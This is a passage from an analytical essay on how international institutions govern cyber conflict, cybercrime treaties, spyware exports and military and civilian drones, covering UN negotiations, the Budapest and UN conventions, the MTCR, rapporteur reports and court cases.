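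Other governments had tried to prevent this. During the negotiations, Canada and Chile, with the support of 41 states, proposed a majority vote on blocked organisations as a last resort, according to the think tank interface's *Position Statement*. The agreed rules instead let the chair reverse an objection only by consensus, so the government that objects to an organisation can also block the reversal. This is better evidence of lock-in than the survival of the 1998 title, because a large group of states tried to change a rule and failed.

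Small states may lose most, because a rich government can consult Microsoft or a university without the UN's help. Kiribati's delegate said the country had built its cybersecurity with outside partners and has few experts of its own. In the session set aside for accredited organisations, 14 asked to speak and López gave each four minutes. They included FIRST, a forum of 874 emergency teams in 118 countries, and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, whose speaker argued for binding agreements.

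Blocked organisations may still be able to join the two informal groups. Canada, Britain and many others hold that objections apply only to formal plenaries. Iran, China and Cuba want the same restrictions everywhere, and China's delegate warned that different rules would reduce the groups to workshops. The groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, so there is no precedent yet.

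### Many forums before the UN

The First Committee's story so far is fairly continuous, but it covers only part of what governments did about the internet. *Governing cyberspace* (Hofmann and Pawlak, 2023) examines the wider field and finds a different order of events. Its theory begins with a new subject that touches many old ones, such as trade, security, development and human rights, and has no obvious institution to handle it.

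They make three predictions. The first is that governments will describe the new subject differently and claim authority over it in different organisations, because they disagree about what is at stake. The second is that these descriptions will at first succeed mainly in regional or specialised organisations whose members think alike, or in new ones that governments create, because a body as large and mixed as the UN is hard to win over. The third is that the resulting patchwork will become expensive, especially for poorer countries that cannot follow negotiations everywhere. Those countries will ask for a single inclusive forum, and the debate will move to a general organisation such as the UN, where old disagreements will harden and governments will not agree on a comprehensive treaty.

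Governments build support in this process by linking and splitting issues. The United States presented the internet as a source of economic growth and later linked it to security and human rights. The EU combined fair competition with rights, Russia stressed the security of information within its borders, and China stressed each state's authority over its own networks. Brazil, India and South Africa gave more weight to access and development.

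American officials linked Chinese equipment for 5G, the latest generation of mobile networks, to national security and took the argument to NATO and the EU, but many European governments had large economic ties with China. The EU treated the equipment as a matter of risk management, which let each member decide for itself. The United States then supported a new conference in Prague in 2019. China argued that the equipment was a matter of development and free trade, not security, which appealed to many poorer countries. The African Union signed a cooperation agreement with Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer.

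Hofmann and Pawlak argue that by the late 2010s, the burden of following so many forums had pushed developing countries towards the UN. Russia and China had wanted a larger UN role from the start, partly because of their permanent seats on the Security Council. The result was two parallel groups in the First Committee and separate cybercrime negotiations in the Third Committee. In the First Committee, Russia and China built support around sovereignty, while the United States and the EU did so around accountability, meaning holding states responsible for breaking existing law and norms.

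This history contradicts a simple version of the claim that the first institution to take up a technology shapes how it is later governed. Russia went to the UN first, but found too little support there and turned to the International Telecommunication Union and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body. The UN now coordinates much of the debate, but it became central through competition among many forums, about two decades after its first resolution on the subject.

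Part of the disagreement comes from how broadly the subject is defined. Hofmann and Pawlak study cyberspace as a whole, including data protection and telephone networks. On the narrower question of how states may attack one another, the First Committee had the earliest continuing mandate at the UN. Governments from the Americas and South-East Asia later based regional measures on its experts' reports. Pierson expects this kind of copying to make an early rule harder to replace.

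The theory also does not easily explain the reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015. American, Russian and Chinese experts agreed on them at the UN in years when, according to the theory, new proposals should have had difficulty in general organisations. The small, closed groups probably helped, since 15 or 20 people can bargain more easily than 193 delegations. Hofmann and Pawlak attended many of the meetings, so they know the bargaining unusually well. But their account of why developing countries turned to the UN relies partly on private conversations with officials, which other scholars cannot check.

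Events since 2023 mostly fit their third prediction. Governments agreed on a permanent forum but not on a treaty, and they carried their old disputes into the forum. They agreed on the forum by consensus in the fourth year of a major war in Europe, which suggests that hardened positions on substance did not prevent bargaining over institutions.

### Treaty or norms

Russia has wanted binding rules throughout. In September 2011 it joined China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in proposing an international code of conduct, and a week later it published a concept for a full convention on information security. Supporters of a convention argue that a voluntary norm leaves a victim with no legal claim when someone breaks it, and that existing law, written before these technologies existed, leaves gaps, such as when a cyberattack justifies self-defence. NAIIS adds that binding obligations could help protect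 supply chains and stop malicious software from spreading. Russia and its allies also see a treaty as the firmest guarantee of sovereignty and non-interference.

Western governments answer that international law already applies and that states should carry out what they have agreed. Negotiating a treaty could take many years, and in the meantime it might suggest that no law governs cyberattacks. They also fear that a convention based on Russia's idea of information security, which treats hostile content as a threat, could give governments legal cover for censorship. Verification would be harder than for any earlier weapon. At the July session, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, said that observers can count guns and follow troops but cannot watch computer code.

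Both sides' positions have weaknesses. Western governments say existing law is sufficient, but states still disagree about whether a cyberattack can count as an armed attack. The United States also has its own operations to protect. Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges before its discovery in 2010, to the United States and Israel. Russia asks for binding rules, but these need someone who can establish that a state has broken them, and Russia objected to organisations because they attribute attacks.

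The sponsor test gives a mixed result. In 1998 Russia asked about a legal ban, but accepted a reference to principles the same year. By 2015 the outcome was eleven voluntary norms, some of which closely matched proposals that American officials were promoting. Russia's opponents now use the norms against it. In February 2022, an hour before the invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled satellite modems there and across Europe. The EU blamed Russia and said the attack was contrary to what all UN members, Russia included, expect of responsible states.

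In return Russia obtained a permanent forum that governments control, a veto over outside participants, and a clause that keeps open the possibility of binding obligations. The change in American behavior is better evidence of the First Committee's influence than the lack of a treaty, because American opposition would probably have stopped a treaty in any forum. The United States cast the only vote against the process in 2005, but it now takes part in a permanent version of it and complains about who may attend. American officials also work outside the forum. In October 2021 the White House brought more than 30 governments together to fight ransomware and did not invite Russia.

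## Cybercrime and spyware in crime, rights and export-control bodies

The First Committee's talks concern what governments do to one another's networks, but most people who break into computers are ordinary criminals, and criminal lawyers took up the subject before disarmament diplomats did. In February 1997, 19 months before Russia's letter about information weapons, the Council of Europe set up a committee of experts on crime in "cyber-space". The Council is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, but it gave this job to its crime specialists.

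### The Budapest Convention

Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States took part in the talks on the Convention on Cybercrime, although they were not members of the Council of Europe. Russia, a member, also took part. According to the Council's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the committee and its drafting group had held 25 meetings by December 2000. They first released a draft in April 2000, so internet companies and privacy groups did not see the text until three years after work began.

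The Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Governments that join must make nine acts criminal. Five concern computers themselves: getting into them without right, intercepting private transmissions, damaging data, disrupting systems, and making or selling tools for any of these. The others are forgery, fraud, child abuse images and large-scale copyright infringement.

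Police also gain powers to order companies to preserve data for up to 90 days and to hand it over, to search computers and, for serious offences, to intercept messages. Most of these powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence, including murder.

Article 15 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) requires safeguards that adequately protect human rights and keep investigative powers proportionate, with independent supervision where "appropriate". It leaves the details to national law. In most of the original signatories, a person could also complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but governments outside Europe can join the treaty without accepting that court's jurisdiction.

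Police who want evidence stored abroad normally ask the other government for it. Article 32 lets them skip this step if the data are public or someone legally entitled to release them agrees. Russia never signed, and from 2004 its foreign ministry campaigned against the treaty, calling Article 32 a threat to sovereignty. Alexander Seger, who used to run the treaty committee's secretariat, replies in Just Security that ministers of the G8, which included Russia, agreed on such a provision in Moscow in 1999. Seger is defending his own institution, but readers can check much of his account against the treaty texts.

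### A second treaty through the Third Committee

Russia tried to move the subject to the UN. It lobbied for a treaty at a UN crime congress in 2010, which led instead to an expert group in Vienna that met seven times over the next decade without agreeing that a treaty was necessary. In 2019 Russia went to the General Assembly's Third Committee. That December the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. Canada voted against, then became a vocal member of the negotiating committee, as EU Cyber Direct notes.

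After failing to persuade the experts, Russia won by a majority vote, much as it had a year earlier when it created its own cyber group in the First Committee. But the resulting treaty differed in most respects from the one Russia had proposed.

| | Budapest Convention (2001) | Russia's proposals | UN convention (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the subject | "Cybercrime", aimed at a "computer system" | Criminal use of "information and communications technologies" | "Cybercrime" in the title, "information and communications technology system" in the text |
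| Offences | Nine | A much longer list, including terrorism, extremism, incitement to subversion, and drug and arms trafficking | Eight of the Budapest nine, without copyright, plus grooming children, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering |
| Collecting data abroad without asking the other government | Allowed if the data are public or someone entitled to release them agrees | Opposed | No such provision |

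Seger calls the new treaty's backbone a copy of Budapest, and the wording supports this. An August 2024 draft (United Nations, 2024) defines an information and communications technology system almost exactly as the Council of Europe had defined a computer system, adding only that it "gathers" and "stores" data. The draft therefore uses Russia's preferred term but keeps the older meaning. Russia disliked "cybercrime" so much that diplomats settled on a title with a long subtitle, although Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that the first Russian draft, presented in 2016, was itself called a convention on combating cybercrime.

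The Budapest wording passes the vocabulary test better than the First Committee's long title did, because a determined sponsor tried to replace it and largely failed. The attempt failed partly because so many countries had already copied the wording. By about 2021, the Council of Europe counted more than 125 states with laws against computer offences and more than 90 with matching police powers. Negotiators who kept the wording did not have to change those laws.

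The negotiating committee could decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, which gave the 60 governments that had opposed the talks more than enough votes to keep new offences out. The rule also stopped Iran from blocking the treaty's human rights safeguards. Iran called votes to delete several of them and lost every one, as Walker and Oliveira (2024) describe in *The final call*. Iran could have blocked such safeguards in the First Committee's cyber working groups, which decide by consensus.

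Russia did gain something from the change of forum. The UN treaty includes a clause protecting sovereignty, and it has no equivalent of Budapest's Article 32 or of the newer Budapest tools for getting evidence across borders. The version of the UN treaty published by the Council of the EU also obliges governments to help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime. "Serious" means a crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, so a government can widen the duty by raising its own penalties. A government that receives a request may refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request was made to punish someone for their political opinions.

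### What the UN treaty offers victims

Unlike the Budapest Convention, the UN convention has an article on victims. Subject to domestic law, it requires governments to provide procedures through which victims can seek compensation and have their views heard in court, and to act on requests to remove child abuse material and intimate images. Article 24, the counterpart of Budapest's safeguards clause, adds a right to an effective remedy against misuse of police powers, but only "as appropriate" and in national courts. It omits Budapest's reference to the European Convention on Human Rights.

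No victim can use these provisions yet, because the convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December 2024, and it gained 72 signatories at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. By late July 2026 the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* listed 79 signatories and three parties, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records 16 more signatures by 25 September, including those of India, Indonesia and the Netherlands. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) gives 96 signatures in early December and still three ratifications. The United States has not signed.

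Qatar ratified the treaty but refused to be bound by its articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, the offences whose victims the treaty treats most generously. Qatar considers these articles incompatible with Islamic law and national values.

### Who may attend, and what comes next

In January 2026 negotiators met in Vienna to write the rules for the conference that will oversee the treaty, but they failed for much the same reason that the UN's cyber talks were struggling. Tennant, who follows the process for a research network, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that Western governments, Japan and some Latin American countries wanted broad access for outside organisations, while Russia, Iran and the African Group wanted strict vetting. The African Group formally rejected the chair's last compromise, and the United States stayed away.

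Russia took the same position in a security forum and a crime forum, which suggests that its interests matter more here than which institution hosts the talks. But the crime setting supplied the template, since both options in the secretariat's draft came from older UN treaties on organised crime and corruption. Opponents of access for outside groups insisted on the organised-crime model, which excludes them from its working groups. According to Tennant, that exclusion is a main reason why nobody can properly monitor the organised-crime treaty.

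*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over how long accreditation should last and whether observers may name particular countries. A group that documents police abuse could hardly give evidence without naming the country where it happened.

Russia is trying again to extend the list of offences. Its delegation complained that Western diplomats had earlier told it to save its extra offences for a protocol (Russian Federation, 2024), and the resolution that adopted the convention provided for negotiations on one. Russia's 2026 draft covers extremism, public disorder and statements about history, with a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computers. China wants to punish the deliberate use of AI to spread false information.

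The United States called the talks on a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention premature, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds an offence. A session on the protocol is due from 18 to 29 January 2027. At least 60 countries must have joined the treaty before its conference can consider adopting a protocol, which then needs two thirds of the votes if consensus fails.

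### Spyware as an export

Both crime treaties forbid breaking into a phone, or selling tools for doing so, "without right". A police force acting under its own country's law normally has that right, and so does its supplier. Commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for secretly reading phones, therefore mostly falls outside the treaties, even when the police use it on a journalist.

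After the Arab uprisings of 2011, protesters and reporters found traces of European surveillance products in Egypt and Libya. Britain and France took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments have coordinated export controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses since 1996. It is a security body, like the arrangement that controls missile exports. In December 2013 its 41 members agreed to require licences for exports related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a device's defences to extract data or change how the device runs.

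They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, since a traveller with an infected phone might then have needed a licence. The control on development technology alarmed security researchers, who find flaws by working out how to exploit them and then explain the method to the manufacturer or to colleagues, often abroad. In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a broad version of the rule and received well over 200 comments, many from researchers and technology companies who feared they would need a licence to report a bug. The same year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the controls.

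American officials went back to Wassenaar, and in December 2017 its members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The United States put its version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. Those who could explain in product terms why the text was wrong got it changed. People whose phones had been hacked had no comparable way to influence the rules, because an export-control body examines what a product does and where it is going, and usually has to get evidence of what a customer did with it from elsewhere.

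The Italian company Hacking Team, for example, held a general licence to export its spyware when hackers published its internal emails in July 2015, revealing its customers. Italy revoked the licence the following spring. This made it harder for abusive governments to buy from the company but did not help the people those governments had already spied on.

The EU's 2021 export regulation went further, allowing governments to require a licence for unlisted surveillance products that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. This brought a human rights standard into export law, but licensing officers still applied it, and the remedy was still to block the sale.

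### Spyware in court

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with suspicious links. He sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which traced them to Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Citizen Lab could establish the attack only because Mansoor had kept the messages. Apple fixed the flaws the spyware exploited within days. Israel's defence ministry licenses NSO's exports, so the spyware used to target Mansoor was a controlled product. The Emirati authorities arrested him in 2017, and he remained in prison for years.

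In 2019 David Kaye, the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, asked governments to stop selling and using spyware until they had rules that protected human rights. Kaye reported to the Human Rights Council, which cannot stop a sale. Evidence of abuse had more effect at the US Commerce Department, which restricted American exports to NSO in November 2021, saying that foreign governments had used its tools against journalists and activists. The trade restriction depended on the kind of evidence that rights investigators collect.

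Courts have offered the most concrete remedies, though the money doesn't always go to the people spied on. Meta's messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO in California in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 phones, relying partly on an American anti-hacking law. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. The judge later cut the punitive part to about $4 million but banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users.

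Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in London, sued Saudi Arabia itself. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the kingdom could not claim immunity, and in January 2026 it awarded him just over £3 million. Collecting the money may be difficult because the Saudi government has stopped taking part in the case. His claim depended on his having been in Britain, where the law allows people to sue foreign states for personal injury. Mansoor, who lived in the Emirates, had no court there that would hear such a claim.

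Britain and France, which had taken spyware to Wassenaar, opened another forum in February 2024. The Pall Mall Process brings together governments, technology companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its 2025 code of practice, which more than 20 governments initially endorsed, recommends that states use these tools lawfully and under supervision, control exports and buy responsibly. The code draws on the UN's norms for state conduct online and, like them, is voluntary. Israel was not among the governments that launched the process.

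In 2013 and 2024, the two sponsors wanted roughly the same kind of market, restricted enough to deny spyware to abusive governments but open enough to supply their own agencies. That consistency supports the selection effect. The change of forum still affected who could take part, since researchers and campaigners who had to lobby Wassenaar from outside could now comment on drafts. Their participation did not produce the moratorium that Kaye had wanted, and the code has no procedure for someone like Mansoor to bring a complaint.

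## Drones in export-control, human rights and aviation bodies

As with spyware, governments controlled exports of military drones before any rights body investigated what buyers did with them. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, flown by radio or programmed in advance. The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation barred such aircraft from flying over another country without its permission, but it does not cover military aircraft. The first institution to deal with large military drones was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six allies set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. UN human rights investigators took up killings by drone after 2002, and aviation regulators wrote detailed rules for small drones once shops were selling them in large numbers.

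### A missile rule for aircraft without pilots

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement, not a treaty. Its 35 current member governments promise to apply the same guidelines under their own export laws, and no tribunal hears complaints about those that don't. The strictest guidelines apply to "Category I", which includes any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, explains in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that the founders used these numbers to define a nuclear-capable missile. Five hundred kilograms was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres was far enough to matter in a small region such as the Middle East.

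Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" to foreign governments' requests to buy Category I items, whatever the buyer's purpose, and agree only on "rare occasions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). They may not sell the factories that make these items at all. Officials have more freedom to approve sales of less capable Category II items, such as a drone that can fly 300 kilometres with a lighter load.

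The regime covers every means of delivering a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon except manned aircraft, which is how drones came under a missile rule. The MTCR's *Missile Technology Control Regime* lists target drones and reconnaissance drones next to cruise missiles. This made sense in the 1980s because, according to the think tank CNAS (2017), drones then had a lot in common with missiles, and many were practice targets that flew one way. An engineer could also replace a drone's camera with a warhead.

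The MTCR's distinction between manned and unmanned aircraft produced odd results once drones improved. An F-16 fighter carries several times the load of the Reaper, the main American armed drone, and some NATO air forces equip their F-16s for nuclear bombs. The MTCR doesn't cover the F-16 because it has a pilot, but the slow, reusable Reaper falls in Category I because it can carry about 1,700 kilograms. The regime's founders sold fighters to dozens of countries and presumably did not want to restrict that trade.

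The guidelines also give officials six questions to ask about a buyer, on subjects such as the buyer's missile and space programmes, the risk that terrorists will obtain the goods, and whether the sale might help someone to deliver a nuclear weapon. None directly addresses whether the buyer will use an armed drone lawfully against people. The omission is understandable in a rule about nuclear missiles, but by the 2010s the same rule also governed the sale of aircraft that air forces mostly used to watch and kill individuals.

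### Rewriting the rule at home

American manufacturers objected for years. An industry representative said in Fortune's *The 1987 missile treaty holding back America's drone industry* (2013) that the drafters had never considered how drones might develop. In 2017 the United States began asking the other members for a change, and in 2018 it proposed moving drones below a certain maximum speed into Category II. It revised the proposal several times to meet their objections, but the MTCR works by consensus, and the members did not adopt it.

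On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration unilaterally announced that it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres per hour. The Reaper's top speed is below 500 kilometres per hour, while most cruise missiles fly at about 900. The Biden administration kept the policy. On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for fighters. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

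The episode meets part of the standard for lock-in. The United States, the regime's most powerful member, tried and failed to change a definition that suited drones badly, so the 1987 threshold is still in the text. It then adopted its own interpretation of the text, which no other member could challenge before a tribunal. It still calls the regime an important part of its security policy.

American officials could legally have done the same in 2013. They hesitated partly because they valued how the guidelines restrained other countries, including Russia, which joined the regime in 1995. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could help justify relaxing it for conventionally armed missiles. This concern was a matter of self-interest, and any government that wanted to keep missiles scarce would have taken it into account.

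Commercial interests help explain the timing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* reports that the 2020 decision followed years of lobbying by large weapons manufacturers. In 2025 an American official told Reuters that the aim was to make the United States the leading supplier rather than leave the market to Turkey and China. The selection effect therefore explains the direction of the change, and the MTCR explains some of the delay.

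### What other countries sold

The Mitchell Institute (2021), which promotes American air power, argued that the Missile Technology Control Regime's export rule was driving American partners to buy from China. China is not a member of the regime, although it agreed in 1992 to follow its guidelines. Journalists and experts have reported that both China and the United Arab Emirates export Category I drones, but an Emirati official told congressional researchers in 2018 that the UAE neither made nor exported them.

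However, much of the spread happened below the threshold. China's Wing Loong II carries about 480 kilograms of weapons. The Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that more than 30 countries have ordered, carries about 150. Turkey, an MTCR member since 1997, could sell TB2s without overcoming a presumption of denial. The rule may have influenced the size of the drones on sale more than their number, although small drones are also cheaper and manufacturers might have built them anyway.

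American refusals to sell drones also had causes other than the MTCR. In 2014 the United States turned down Jordan's request for unarmed Predators, although the manufacturer had designed that version to stay below the missile threshold. Jordan bought armed Chinese drones instead. The United States had its own drone policy, and officials worried about regional balances and secret technology.

Meanwhile, the regime attracted few new producers. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2022) found that membership had largely stopped growing after the early 2000s, and that only three states had used a procedure created in 2014 for following the guidelines without joining.

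In October 2016 the Obama administration tried to fill the gap on lawful use. It persuaded more than 40 governments to declare that the laws of war and human rights law apply to armed drones, and that exporters should consider a buyer's record of respecting those laws. Jensen (2016) noted in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* that China and Israel, which sold drones, and France and the Emirates, which bought them, had not joined the declaration. A critique on Lawfare, a website on national security law, predicted that the declaration would barely affect the spread of armed drones and might obstruct American exports.

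Endorsements eventually reached 53, and the signatories were meant to draft more detailed standards. In recommendations published by Amnesty International (2023), campaign groups asked them to consult communities affected by drone strikes. The signatories never published the standards.

### Counting the dead

On 3 November 2002 an American Predator fired a missile at a car in Yemen and killed six men. Asma Jahangir, a Pakistani lawyer, was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert appointed by the UN's main human rights body to investigate them. She told the American government that the strike looked like an unlawful killing. It replied in 2003 that military operations against al-Qaeda were outside her mandate, because the laws of war governed them. For more than a decade, American officials repeated this argument about which institution could examine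 drones.

Jahangir's successor, the Australian law professor Philip Alston, published a study of targeted killings in 2010. Human rights law allows officials to kill someone only when strictly necessary to protect life, so Alston concluded that a planned drone killing outside an armed conflict would almost never be legal. He also wanted governments to disclose their legal reasons, their rules for choosing targets and the number of civilians they had killed.

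Christof Heyns, a South African who succeeded Alston, reported to the UN General Assembly in 2013. Heyns thought that armed drones were not illegal in themselves and that existing law was adequate. He feared that governments would stretch words such as "imminent" and "self-defence" to permit killings far from any battlefield. (He wrote a separate report that year on lethal autonomous robots.)

Ben Emmerson, a British barrister who held the UN post on counter-terrorism, examined individual strikes. Pakistani officials told him they had recorded at least 330 strikes since 2004 and at least 2,200 deaths, including at least 400 civilians. In his final report, in early 2014, he identified 30 strikes, in several countries, for which there was plausible evidence of civilian casualties, and asked the responsible governments to explain each one publicly.

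Pakistan raised the use of drones at the Human Rights Council, and American diplomats stayed away from the negotiations on its draft resolution. A State Department spokeswoman said the Council was the wrong forum for discussing a single weapons delivery system. On 28 March 2014 the Council adopted the resolution by 27 votes to 6, with 14 abstentions. It urged governments to use drones lawfully and openly, and to investigate promptly when a strike appeared to have broken the law. The six opponents included the United States, Britain and France, all of which possessed or were buying Reapers. Any one of them could have blocked the text under a consensus rule, but the Council decides by majority vote, so they could only decline to follow it.

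A licensing officer can find a Reaper's range and payload in the manufacturer's specifications before the sale. Emmerson, who investigated strikes by such drones, needed witnesses, photographs and medical records, often from places that outsiders could not safely visit, and only the attacking government knew whom it had meant to hit.

In July 2016 the Obama administration said that its 473 strikes outside recognised war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, had counted between 380 and 801 civilian deaths in much the same strikes. American officials said they had intelligence the journalists lacked, but did not publish it. The rapporteurs' pressure may have helped persuade the administration to release its figures, though American journalists and campaigners had also demanded them. In 2019 President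 Trump cancelled the main requirement to publish annual figures.

The remedies also differed. Refusing an export takes effect before anyone is hurt, and the refusing government bears little of the cost, while investigation and compensation come after a strike, from the government that carried it out. In 2016 the United States paid more than a million euros to the family of Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker killed in a strike while al-Qaeda held him hostage. The family of two Yemenis killed in a 2012 strike says a Yemeni security official gave a relative a bag holding $100,000 without explanation. The UN reports created no procedure through which either family could claim compensation.

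### The base at Ramstein

The dead in the Yemeni strike, in the village of Khashamir, included Salem bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. An American court dismissed a suit by the family, ruling in 2017 that judges could not review the decision to strike. Two relatives, Ahmed and Khaled bin Ali Jaber, had already sued in Cologne in 2014, because the drones depended on a satellite relay at Ramstein, an American air base in western Germany.

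As GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) explains, the curvature of the Earth prevents pilots in the United States from controlling a drone over Yemen directly. The control data passes through Germany, so the relatives asked Germany to protect them from a strike. They lost in Cologne in 2015. A higher court in Münster ruled in 2019 that Germany had to work towards American compliance with international law at the base. The Federal Administrative Court reversed that decision in 2020, ruling that the government had done enough by raising the matter diplomatically.

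The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the relatives' complaint on 15 July 2025, but it accepted part of their legal argument. Newsday reported the court's view that Germany can have a concrete duty to protect foreigners abroad if there is a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law. The judges found that this case did not meet those conditions. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which supported the relatives, complained in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) that the court had imposed no obligation to act even though nobody disputed the base's central role.

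After eleven years the relatives had no compensation and no finding against the United States, which was not a party. Their case may matter more for people affected by German arms exports. *Vertrauen und Vertretbarkeit* (2025), an article on the German constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog, argues that the ruling is highly relevant to licences for weapons deliveries to Israel. If later courts agree, German export officers might have to consider the people in the place where a weapon will land, which the MTCR does not address.

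### Cameras and a safety agency

Aviation regulators took on small civilian drones, but first had to establish that the machines were aircraft. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to fine Raphael Pirker $10,000 for recklessly flying a foam drone around the University of Virginia in 2011 while making a promotional film. A judge dismissed the fine because the FAA had no binding rules on model aircraft. In November 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in such cases, reinstated the FAA's case. It ruled that Pirker's drone met the legal definition of an aircraft, which covers any device used for flight in the air.

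In 2012 Congress told the FAA to bring civilian drones safely into the national airspace. The law defined an unmanned aircraft as an "aircraft" that nobody on board could control. The FAA therefore asked the same questions about drones as it did about aeroplanes, including how an operator on the ground would avoid other aircraft and what would happen if the radio link failed.

Ten days after the law took effect, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, petitioned the FAA for privacy rules. EPIC expected companies and police forces to use drones as cheap flying cameras to watch people. The agency dismissed the petition 33 months later, partly on the ground that privacy was not an immediate safety concern. EPIC sued 125 days after the dismissal. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016), the D.C. Circuit ruled that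 the group had missed the 60-day deadline to challenge the dismissal and could not yet challenge the new drone rule, which was still a proposal.

The FAA finished the rule that June. It required operators of small commercial drones to keep them in sight, fly in daylight or twilight, and obey speed and altitude limits. The agency declined to regulate what the cameras recorded. It said that it had regulated cameras only where they affected safe flight, never to protect privacy, and that Congress had not mentioned privacy in the drone provisions. It added that regulating privacy would greatly expand its authority "as a safety agency".

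EPIC sued again and lost again in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), when the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case without deciding whether the FAA had to consider privacy. A plaintiff in an American federal court must show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. EPIC offered statements from two members of its advisory board, in Florida and Boston, who feared that drones would watch them. The judges found that this harm depended on too many uncertain steps. The rule would have to bring more drones to those places, and the drones would have to carry cameras, record images and invade the two members' privacy.

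Jeremy Rifkin's group had done better against NIH in the 1980s, when it also raised a question outside the agency's usual expertise. Rifkin's group could rely on an environmental law that bound every federal agency, whereas EPIC had only an aviation law that did not address privacy. EPIC had also missed a deadline.

Other parts of government addressed some of the privacy concerns. The White House asked the Commerce Department to bring companies and privacy groups together, and in 2016 many of them agreed on voluntary privacy practices. Florida had already required police to get a warrant before collecting evidence with a drone, and California extended its privacy law to people who fly cameras over private land. Americans' protection from a neighbour's drone therefore depends heavily on which state they live in.

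EU aviation rules of 2019, by contrast, require the operator of even a very light drone to register if the drone carries a sensor that can capture personal data, unless it is a toy. Aviation officials can evidently take account of cameras when the law requires it, so the FAA's refusal owed more to its statute than to the habits of aviation regulators.

EPIC did get one of its requests, on safety grounds. It had urged the FAA to make drones broadcast their identity by radio, and EPIC's *Federal Court Upholds Regulations for Drone Hobbyists* (2018) noted that such rules were coming. The FAA began enforcing them in March 2024. People nearby can now read a drone's identification number with a phone, but only officials can match it to an owner.

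### Foreign drones and the radio regulator

The FAA's rules for small drones were the same wherever a drone was made, and the Chinese company DJI came to dominate the American market while those rules were in force. The main limits on foreign drones came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most devices with a radio before anyone can sell them in the United States. The FCC cannot approve anything on its "Covered List" of equipment that security officials consider an unacceptable risk.

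In December 2024 Congress gave security agencies a year to review DJI's equipment, after which the FCC would have to list it. No agency published a review. On 22 December 2025 the FCC listed every foreign-made drone, along with important foreign-made parts. The FCC's fact sheet (2025) mentioned criminals, terrorists and hostile foreign actors, and the upcoming football World Cup in the United States. Models already approved stayed on sale, and owners could keep flying them.

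The commission relied on a determination by an interagency body of security officials. Two weeks later the Pentagon sent another, which the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026) reproduces. This second determination exempted drones that the Pentagon had tested for security, and drones made in the United States with more than 65 per cent domestic parts by cost. Officials said they limited the exemption in time so that they could reassess whether even imports that had passed the security tests threatened domestic drone manufacturers.

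On 21 July 2026 the FCC (2026) announced an extension of the exemptions and asked for comments on a ban on private sales of foreign "military-grade" drones. The accompanying notice (FCC, 2026) extends the exemptions to 1 January 2028.

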